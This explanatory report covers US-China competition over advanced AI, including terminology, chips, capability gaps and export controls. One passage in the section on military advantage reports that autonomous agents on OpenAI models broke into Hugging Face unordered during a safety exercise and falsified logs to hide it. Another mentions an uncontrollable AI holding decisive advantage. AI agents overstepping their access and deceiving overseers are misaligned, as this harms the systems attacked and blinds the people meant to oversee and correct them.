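# Great-power competition over advanced AI: national security, political leadership and public opinion

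## What are the great powers competing over?

The great powers, chiefly the United States and China, are competing to build, use and control the most capable AI systems. A great power is a state that can shape the international order and defend itself against any other state. Russia arguably qualifies because of its nuclear weapons, but it has no AI industry near the frontier, so in AI the term mostly means the United States and China.

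In an order published in January 2025, President Donald Trump made it US policy to strengthen the country's "global AI dominance" for the sake of its security, its economy and human well-being (Federal Register, 2025). Dominance could mean a richer economy, a stronger military, a world that runs on American technology, or a lead so large that nobody could ever challenge it. Some of these are certainly real prizes, but a lead that large may not be possible.

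### The terms, and one that has changed its meaning

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans, though definitions differ on how capable it must be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets the bar at the most competent humans. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) defines AGI as being as good as or better than human capabilities in all cognitive domains, and adds that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. These two standards don't quite match, because a system could meet the first but not the second.

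The second half is closer to what most writers call superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimated timelines have shortened considerably since then, and a few academics hold that AGI is already here. When two officials talk of a race to AGI, one may therefore mean a goal that is decades away and the other a goal that somebody has already reached.

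Since 29 September 2026, "super intelligence" has also been the US government's official term for artificial intelligence. In the White House executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". For now, the new term has exactly the same legal meaning as the old one, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). That meaning is broad enough to include spam filters. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that humans have set, according to the summary of the statute in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*.

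Trump said the new name better captures the technology's promise. But it causes confusion because scientists already use the word for AI that beats humans at every conceivable task, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) points out. The "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue", for example, is about AI in general, which VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, had to explain to its readers. The White House announced that President Xi Jinping had agreed to the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Yet Xi spoke of artificial intelligence in the Chinese account of the two leaders' November meeting, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The September order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose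 a new statutory definition, which only Congress could enact.

### From chips to working systems

Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Its supply chain starts with a few firms. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. TSMC depends on lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands, the only seller of the most advanced kind. The fast memory that sits beside the processor comes mainly from two South Korean companies and one American one. A government with authority over any of these firms can block a sale, usually through export controls, which require a licence to send listed goods, software or technology to certain places or users.

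The chips also need data centres to house them and electricity to run them. A large data centre draws hundreds of megawatts, as much as a mid-sized city. Governments influence where data centres are built and how they are powered through planning permission, grid connections, subsidies and electricity prices.

Training comes next. A developer runs a vast quantity of text and other data through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the data well. Further rounds of training reward good answers and completed tasks. A common rule of thumb for the first and largest stage is

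$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Llama 3.1, a model that the American company Meta released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters in its largest version and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A good chip of that generation managed about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 16,000 of them needed some 70 days. With a tenth of the chips the same run would take almost two years, by which time the frontier would have moved on. That is the case for denying a rival chips, in one line of arithmetic. The weak point is that better algorithms can get the same performance out of a smaller *C*.

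Governments can intervene in AI training through funding, testing requirements and security rules. Security matters more than one might expect because the training hardware produces a file of parameters that a spy can copy.

In deployment, the developer runs copies of the finished model, which answer users' questions or work as agents, carrying out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Every copy needs compute, so a country can have an excellent model but too few chips to use it widely. A government can buy the system for its own agencies, ban it, or restrict who may rent the chips. Renting can get around export controls because a company in one country can use a data centre in another without importing anything. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the Trump administration announced restrictions on 16 November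 2026 to stop Chinese companies from getting access to advanced American chips this way.

Most controls on deployment don't work on open-weight models, because their developers publish the trained parameters. Anyone with the hardware can then run and modify the models, and no government can withdraw the copies already downloaded. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters and sells access, so it can cut off a customer.

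### The prizes

The most ordinary prize is economic growth. AI can do work that people now do, and if it can also do research, it may speed up the development of new technology. When Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to apply AI to science, in November 2025, he described AI as a frontier of scientific discovery and economic growth and spoke of a race for global dominance in it (Ballotpedia, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). Governments want growth for its own sake and because relative economic size translates into relative power. If two economies start at the same size and one grows at 2 per cent a year and the other at 5, the second will be about 50 per cent larger after 14 years and able to pay for correspondingly larger armed forces.

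AI will almost certainly bring some economic gain, but explosive growth is a forecast. Rendall and colleagues report that more than half of the participants in the 2023 survey of AI researchers thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. But AI researchers have no special expertise in how economies absorb inventions, and sceptics argue that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they make anyone richer. Growth is also the one prize that rivals can largely share. For example, a drug that a Chinese laboratory discovers with AI will work on American patients.

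Military and intelligence advantage is harder to share. Patell and Guest (2026) write in *Demonstrating Restraint* that if one state alone had AI that outperformed humans at most or all cognitive tasks, it might design new offensive or defensive weapons, mount devastating cyber-attacks, or run far better influence operations abroad. Even a defence ministry that doubts some of these claims cannot ignore them. The cyber-attacks are the easiest to imagine. According to Reuters reporting cited by VOA, nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in 2026 during what was meant to be a safety exercise, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Nobody had ordered the attack, so the episode is evidence of how poorly the agents' owners controlled them as much as of what the agents could do.

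The rest of the list is speculative, and even the real part is hard to measure. Intelligence services can count missiles and aircraft, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI has no equivalent to count, and that existing assessments of what models can do are imprecise and often wrong. Each side therefore has to guess how much AI capability the other already has.

Governments also compete for influence over other countries' technology. A country that builds its hospitals, tax offices and telephone networks on a foreign supplier's chips and models will find it expensive to leave, and the supplier's government may gain a say over standards, access to the data and the power to threaten a cut-off. In 2025 the Trump administration set out to promote exports of the whole American AI "stack", from chips to applications, under an order reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Promoting the Export of the American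 AI Technology Stack* (2025). The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission sees a similar aim in Beijing's industrial strategy for fields including chips and AI, which it believes is partly meant to make every other country more dependent on China. The Commission's mandate is to look for threats from China, which gives it an interest in reading Chinese motives this way, but countries have come to depend on foreign suppliers like this before, in energy and telecommunications. It is less clear how strong such dependence will be in AI. Replacing a data centre is slow and costly, but a customer can often swap one model for another in an afternoon. An open-weight model gives its country of origin prestige and makes its technology familiar abroad, but that country's government cannot shut off the copies others already have.

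The great powers are competing for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all others and keep that position. The argument that AI could confer one has four steps. First, AI becomes good enough at AI research to speed up its own improvement. Second, a lead of months widens into a lead of years. Third, the leader uses that lead to build weapons or cyber tools that disarm its rivals. Fourth, the rivals can neither retaliate nor catch up. The argument fails if any step fails. If, purely for illustration, each step had a 50 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 6 per cent.

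Patell and Guest think it "not at all clear" that such an advantage is possible. The leader would have to push the expected harm from a retaliatory strike below a disastrous level, which they say would require meeting a whole set of demanding technical conditions. Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence is therefore an open question. Rendall and colleagues cite other analysts who argue that espionage could make any lead short-lived. The present evidence favours the doubters. But even 6 per cent is frightening when a country's survival is at stake, and a government may act on that fear without settling the technical question. The feared lead could also belong to a company. Patell and Guest note that when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

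Rendall and colleagues add that, unlike in earlier arms races, the winner might be unable to control the system it had built, in which case the system itself would hold the decisive advantage.

### The Manhattan Project proposal

The best-known official call to race for AGI came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a twelve-member body that Congress created in 2000 to study the security implications of trade with China. In November 2024 its members voted unanimously for a report with 32 recommendations. The first of the ten they considered most important was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

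The proposal had two parts. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority and funding to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the top grade in a system that requires American suppliers to fill certain orders before all others. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover, that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the Commission had more or less left the details to the executive branch.

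The wartime Manhattan Project also relied on contractors, but the Army owned the plants and the product. Under the Commission's recommendation, private companies would own both unless the contracts provided otherwise. Critics' more basic complaint, which is fair, was that the Commission had produced very little evidence that China was racing to build AGI. The recommendation makes sense if AGI would give a decisive advantage and China is seeking it. If the countries are competing for growth or exports instead, being first by a few months is worth much less, and a crash programme is an odd way to pursue those goals.

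### A short chronology

- July 2017: China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a national plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.
- October 2022: The US Commerce Department imposed licence requirements on exports to China of advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making them.
- November 2024: The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for its programme on the model of the Manhattan Project.
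- January 2025: DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American reasoning models then on sale.
- July 2025: The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, a programme of lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres and wider exports of American AI.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi met in Beijing, and their governments afterwards set up a joint Board of Trade.
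- September 2026: At their second meeting of the year, in Washington, the two leaders agreed to continue talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting dangerous incidents.
- November 2026: Trump and Xi met for the third time that year, in Shenzhen, where Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

### Who decides what counts as winning

Three domestic forces influence what each state does, so saying that "China" wants one thing and "the United States" another is a convenient simplification.

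Security agencies (armed forces, intelligence services and the officials who license exports) assess the threat from abroad and are also large buyers of AI. Patell and Guest record that the Pentagon has awarded contracts with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In June 2026 Trump signed another order, directing agencies to harden federal systems against AI-enabled attacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and an attack vector. Agencies that see AI in both ways have reasons to speed up its development and reasons to restrain it.

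Leaders do not always say which prize they are competing for. Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" without specifying what the winner gets. He tightened the chip rules, and three days later in Shenzhen he assured Xi, according to The Straits Times, that there would never be a problem between the two countries while the two leaders were in charge.

Citizens pay for the competition through taxes and electricity bills and live with the new construction it requires, and many Americans are unenthusiastic. Tom's Hardware cites a poll in which 79 per cent of Americans considered AI safety more important than having frontier models, and 73 per cent said they would push back against a data centre in their neighbourhood. American voters can punish a government that ignores them. China's leaders face no national election, but they still have reason to worry about AI's effects on jobs and public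 order.

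## Who is ahead, and are both sides running the same race?

The United States leads China in the performance of its best models, computing power and private investment, while China leads in electricity, industrial robots and the number of AI researchers it educates. The figure quoted most often, the number of months by which Chinese models trail American ones, is also the easiest to misread.

### The best models

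In April 2026 Stanford University's annual AI Index reported that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". The top American model led by 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). Three months later Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). It also finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a general ranking of text answers, and cost 40% less. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that "China has caught up in frontier AI", in a report quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces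 AI gap with U.S*.

Both the Stanford figure and the Kimi rankings come from Arena, a website where users see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into ratings, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. The top models score around 1,500, so a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, and users would prefer the American answer about 56% of the time. That is a small lead, but the percentage means very little because the zero on the scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6% without any change in the models. Voters can also rarely check whether a long proof is correct or a program is secure.

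Kimi K3 leads at web design, but it did much worse than the best American models in hacking tests by two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the model came out, reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps needed to break into a simulated company network, against 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test on 41 known software flaws, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards and had run only a few tests on Kimi K3, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

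### How to calculate a lag in months

The basic method is to score the trailing model, find out when the leading models first reached that score, and count the months in between. Everything then depends on the score. CAISI (2026) uses a technique from school examinations, in which a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

One evaluation method finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the test results, giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. By this method, DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

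DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks implied a lag of two months. Its technical paper put the lag at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On three mathematics competitions, V4 Pro came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5, the best American model CAISI tested. But it scored 46% to GPT-5.5's 79% on a set of abstract puzzles that developers cannot freely see, and 44% to 78% on CAISI's private programming test. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the lag of open-weight models by almost a factor of two. CAISI is an American agency and may like an American lead, but it committed to its tests before seeing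 the results, while DeepSeek picked which tests to report.

The gap is also hard to measure because companies release models in jumps. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). It was more than eight months behind counting from GPT-5, and five months behind counting from Gemini. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 prefers to draw a smooth trend line through each country's models and measure the gap between the lines. A straight line between the two American models puts Kimi K2.6 about seven months behind. That seems the fairest of the three estimates, although it assumes steady progress between releases.

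### Two estimates that are not national gaps

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the highest-scoring open model then available and found the most recent date on which the overall leader was not significantly better. To test significance, Epoch resampled the benchmark results many times, recalculated every score, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead at least 5% of the time, which is a generous standard. When it required the open model's main score to be higher, the estimate rose to six months.

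The same analysis found a gap of 8 points on the index. The frontier has been gaining 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so one can also convert the points into time:

$$\text{lag} = 12 \times \frac{8}{14} \approx 7 \text{ months}$$

The same set of scores has produced estimates of four, six and seven months, depending on how the gap is defined, and none of these is a mistake. If one institute estimates four months and another eight, the difference may therefore reflect their definitions rather than a halving of the gap.

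Epoch measured these gaps between open and closed models, not between countries. OpenAI's American gpt-oss counts as open, and Alibaba's Chinese Qwen3-Max counts as closed. The result looks like a national gap because this spring the best open models happened to be Chinese and the best closed ones American. It would no longer look like one if Moonshot and DeepSeek made their next models closed. Epoch also leaves out models without enough public test results, and warns that leading closed laboratories do not always release their best work.

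The British estimate of open-weight models' lag in hacking ability is smaller still. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models. The stronger, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, matched an American model four months older on 70 short hacking tasks and one nearly seven months older on long simulated attacks. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results. It tested no closed Chinese models, and its simulated networks had no defenders. It also could not tell whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that two American models had made in April. By October the best open model on Epoch's own cyber index, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

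Another Epoch AI comparison, which sorts models by country, comes closest to a national measure. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Epoch found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The comparison predates Kimi K3, and it too covers only models that outsiders can test.

Analysts disagree about whether the gap is widening or narrowing. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, suggests that it may be widening because American companies now use AI to speed up the development of their next models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) suggest the opposite. They write that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 model of 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich. Both could be true,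 since a follower can become good enough for most customers while the leader pulls away on the hardest problems. A reasonable summary is that the lag in 2026 is half a year or a little more, and the evidence for a trend in either direction is weak.

### Compute, chips, power, money and people

Total compute is harder to count than models because owners keep their data centres secret. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) listed the large AI systems they could identify from public information up to March 2025. The United States had about 75% of the computing power on the list and China about 15%. Pilz and colleagues estimated that the list covered only 10 to 20% of the world total, and Chinese owners had good reasons to keep their systems off it. The figures also count machines by location, although their users are sometimes in another country.

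The compute used to train individual models shows a similar pattern. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 10²⁵ operations to train V4 Pro, while OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 and Elon Musk's xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4. Epoch labels both American figures speculative. If they are roughly right, DeepSeek reached GPT-5's level eight months later with about a seventh of the compute. Later developers can match earlier models with less compute because algorithms improve and they can train on existing models' answers. American companies accuse their Chinese rivals of training on their models' answers without permission.

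China makes few advanced AI chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, could make no more than 200,000 that year. He had an interest in a low number, since it suggested that his controls were working. But counting chips also makes Huawei's output look closer to Nvidia's than it is, because Huawei's chips are less powerful than Nvidia's best. American companies sell millions of chips, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, so the United States would also look weak in a strict count of domestic production.

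China has a very large advantage in electricity. It used more than 10 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, about two and a half times as much as the United States, and it adds new power stations much faster. But national totals don't measure the power available to data centres, because they include uses such as steelworks and air conditioners, and a data centre needs spare power at its own site. American developers often wait years for a grid connection. Chinese developers have the power but not enough good chips, and domestic chips offset some of their advantage by using more electricity for the same work.

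The United States leads China by a wide margin in private AI investment, with $109 billion against $9 billion in 2024, according to Stanford's index. The American figure rose to $285.9 billion in the next edition, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). The index counts money that investors put into AI companies but leaves out what large firms spend from their own profits, such as the 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) that Alibaba pledged in February 2025 for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. It also misses much of the Chinese state's contribution. A national chip fund raised 344 billion yuan in 2024, and in 2025 Beijing announced a venture fund meant to raise about a trillion yuan over 20 years for AI and other technologies. Cheap land, cheap power and loans from state banks are harder to add up. Nobody has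 a reliable total for state support, and adding up announced funds would overstate it because governments often raise less than they promise.

The best-known count of AI researchers comes from MacroPolo, an American think tank, which looked at who published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of the top fifth of these researchers, 47% had taken their first degree in China and 18% in the United States. But 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China, whose share had risen from 11% in 2019. More recent publication figures favour China, which produces 41% of the top papers, according to Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford index. Conference papers are a worse guide than they used to be, since the leading American companies now publish little of their most valuable research.

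The use of AI across the economy may matter most in the long run, but it is also the most poorly measured. China's official internet survey counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, more than a third of the population. Microsoft estimated that only about 16% of working-age people in China used AI in the second half of that year, compared with 28% in the United States. Microsoft relied on data from its own products, which few Chinese people use, while the Chinese survey would count someone who had tried a chatbot once. The comparison is clearer in factories. Chinese companies installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half the world total, while American companies installed about 34,000. Many of those robots contain no AI in the modern sense, but AI is easier to introduce in a factory that already has robots and sensors.

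### What Beijing wants from AI

The idea of a race to superintelligence fits American companies better than it fits the US or Chinese government. OpenAI and Meta openly say they want to build superintelligence, and they are funding the work mainly with private money. Official Chinese documents on AI are mostly about using it.

Premier Li Qiang introduced the slogan "AI Plus" in March 2024. In August 2025 the State Council turned it into a plan to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. The plan aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It includes no method for measuring penetration and no target date for AGI. In its recommendations for the current five-year plan (2026–2030), the Communist Party tells officials to seize the commanding heights of AI's application in industry. Xi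 Jinping gave the same instruction in an April 2025 speech to the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, when he asked for AI strongly oriented towards applications.

Chinese companies' choices mostly fit this picture. The German broadcaster DW describes the companies as following "a very different path" from their American rivals, with dozens of open models built on technology that is merely good enough. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

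Some evidence suggests that China is also pursuing AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was only a beginning and that the company's ultimate goal was superintelligence. His roadmap had three stages: AI that learns from people, AI that acts on its own to assist them, and AI that improves itself and surpasses them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has long described AGI as his company's purpose. The Politburo called for attention to the development of AGI in April 2023, and the city of Beijing published measures to promote it the following month. The Chinese phrase translated as AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, so these government texts are weaker evidence than some English translations suggest.

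Companies' stated goals are poor evidence of a government's goals, even in China. An ambitious goal helps Alibaba sell shares and recruit engineers. Beijing's handling of the country's scarce chips is better evidence. It has left them spread among competing companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek and Moonshot. If it believed the first superintelligence would decide the whole contest, it would probably pool them. It might have done so in secret, but such a project would need tens of thousands of chips and hundreds of specialists, which would be hard to hide for long.

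It is less clear whether Beijing puts adoption first by choice or necessity. A country short of advanced chips might sensibly concentrate on uses that need fewer of them, then change course when its supply improved. But the official emphasis on applications goes back to the State Council's 2017 plan, before the United States restricted chip exports to China, which suggests that the preference is at least partly real. Both explanations may be true, but if the chip shortage is part of the reason, China's current restraint is less likely to last.

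### Who tells the race story

The official American account of an AI race with China goes back at least to 2021. That year the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, extended the argument to superintelligence in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays with a chapter arguing that the free world must prevail. Five months later the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AI. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 persuaded many people in Washington that the race was close.

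Companies have found the idea of a race with China useful. In March 2025 OpenAI cited Chinese competition when it asked the White House for relief from state AI laws and for freedom to train on copyrighted material. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as Rendall and colleagues note. The Common Dreams opinion article *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* collects blunter examples. Kevin O'Leary, a businessman and television personality whose plan for a huge data centre in Utah faces local opposition, told CNN that China would take over American democracy if the United States stopped building data centres. Alex Karp, whose company Palantir sells data-analysis software to armed forces and police, answered worries about surveillance by saying that Americans would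 have far fewer rights if their country lost the lead.

Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, calls all this a "performative manipulation" to justify an unpopular construction boom. It points out that Trump and Xi spent most of their September meeting on trade, which would be surprising if the survival of democracy depended on AI. The suspicion is reasonable because the people who warn most loudly about losing often profit from trying to win. Their warnings could still be true, though, and the test results and chip counts above don't depend on their motives.

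Critics also argue that belief in a race could create one. American officials who believe China is racing speed up their own programmes and try to slow China's. Chinese officials see a rival that seeks "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance, in the words of Trump's AI Action Plan, and decide they must catch up. They invest more, which the Americans take as proof that China was racing. Something similar happened with nuclear missiles after John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, when the United States was actually ahead. The Americans built many more missiles anyway, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade catching up.

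The critics' claim that American talk of an AI race provokes China to race is plausible but only partly supported by evidence. Beijing put more money and urgency into domestic chips after the American controls of 2022, but it had already set targets for self-sufficiency in 2015, so the controls strengthened an existing policy. Nobody has produced evidence that Beijing has responded to talk of a race by starting its own superintelligence project. For now, the better-supported claim is that such talk makes that response more likely.

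### Planning for what a rival could do

Defenders of a fast American programme reply that the United States should not base its plans on China's present intentions, because a government can change its aims much faster than it can build chip factories and power lines. Foreigners also cannot know what Chinese leaders intend, since those leaders have reason to sound peaceful in any case. AI makes the problem worse because much of the equipment is interchangeable. A data centre that China builds to run factory software under AI Plus could, with suitable chips and networking, help to train a frontier model. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel reported by VOA that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. If the lag really is about seven months, China would not need many years to close it after deciding to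 try.

This is a good argument for watching a rival and being prepared, but a weaker one for racing to develop AI faster. A state that plans only for a rival's capabilities will see a threat in almost anything the rival builds, including a data centre meant for hospitals, and the rival will find that state's preparations just as threatening. Many sensible precautions do not require faster AI development. The United States can protect its model parameters from theft, harden its power grid and hospitals against AI-enabled attacks, and keep enough computing power in reserve to respond if China speeds up.

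It can also look for signs that Beijing has changed its mind. Before a Chinese crash programme produced a model, its managers would have to move chips from many companies to a few sites and find power for them. Well-known researchers might stop publishing, and companies might stop giving away their best models. The last sign would be easy to see but hard to interpret, since a company may also close its models because it wants to charge for them.

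## How do chip controls work, and have they slowed China?

American export controls have left Chinese companies with less computing power than they want. The controls have not clearly widened the gap between the two countries' best models. Since late 2025, the Chinese government has also kept out many of the chips that the US government was willing to let companies sell.

### Why chips are a chokepoint

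China cannot quickly replace the advanced AI chips it buys from abroad. The few foreign firms that can make them in large numbers took decades to learn how, and a new factory costs tens of billions of dollars.

Most advanced chip factories are outside the United States, but American law applies to them through the foreign direct product rule. If a foreign factory uses certain American technology, software or machines to make a chip, the United States claims the right to control where that chip goes. Almost all of these factories depend on American tools, so a processor made in Taiwan can need an American licence to enter China even if it never passes through the United States.

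The export controls that began in October 2022 cover advanced chips, the servers that contain them and chipmaking equipment. Later rules added high-bandwidth memory. The equipment controls matter because without them China could make the chips it can no longer import.

Exporters apply for licences to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau can review applications with a presumption of denial, which usually leads to refusal, or decide them case by case. A chip can therefore go from practically banned to available without leaving the control list. That happened to Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip one generation behind the company's best, in January 2026, after Trump decided to allow its sale.

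### How the rules score a chip

Since October 2023 the bureau has rated chips by total processing performance, or TPP:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these operations make up most of an AI model's computation. The formula includes a factor of 2 because chip makers count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number, and the rule uses whichever length gives the highest score.

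Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 495 trillion of these operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

$$2 \times 495 \times 16 \approx 15{,}800$$

A chip that is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers has the same total processing performance (TPP) for both, because TPP multiplies speed by the length of the numbers. Exporting a data-centre chip to China generally requires a licence if its TPP is 4,800 or more. The threshold is lower for chips that pack their computing power into a small area.

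TPP measures only how fast a chip calculates, but a chip running a finished model often spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Nvidia took advantage of this with the H20, which scores only about 2,400 but has fast memory. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House of Representatives' committee on China, complained in July 2025 that the H20 was far better than anything Chinese firms could make, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. He suggested a moving limit, set just above the best chip China could produce in quantity.

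The January 2026 rule does take memory into account. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) considers licences for China case by case if a chip has a performance score below 21,000 and moves less than 6,500 gigabytes a second to and from memory. The H200 qualifies, with the same score as the H100 and a memory speed of 4,800 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits, with a score of about 36,000 and a memory speed of about 8,000 gigabytes a second.

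### The November 2026 rule

The interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting large numbers of the chips they cannot import. An interim final rule applies before the public has commented on it, a procedure that agencies often reserve for emergencies (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

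The main provision applies worldwide. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. In H100s, the threshold is

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ chips}$$

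or about 330 of the newer B200s. That is not much for training. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, 760 H100s would take more than a year to do the 10²⁵ operations that Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Companies cannot get around the limit by spreading the work over several sites, because the rule adds together "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as one system. The rule also covers access through an intermediary and still applies after the chips are sold. For example, the operator of a Malaysian data centre that bought its chips for local customers needs American permission to later rent more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company, according to the National Law Review (2026).

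Suppliers must check whom their customers serve. They must keep records of the data centre's own checks, including whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly own or control its clients. If a data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, the supplier must resolve that warning sign before shipping. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts computing used only to recommend products or posts, such as a social network's feed.

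A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers send monthly reports on who gets which chips. The exemption does not let them rent the chips to Chinese customers, because the worldwide control has no exception for American-owned data centres. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to order advanced chips from foreign factories.

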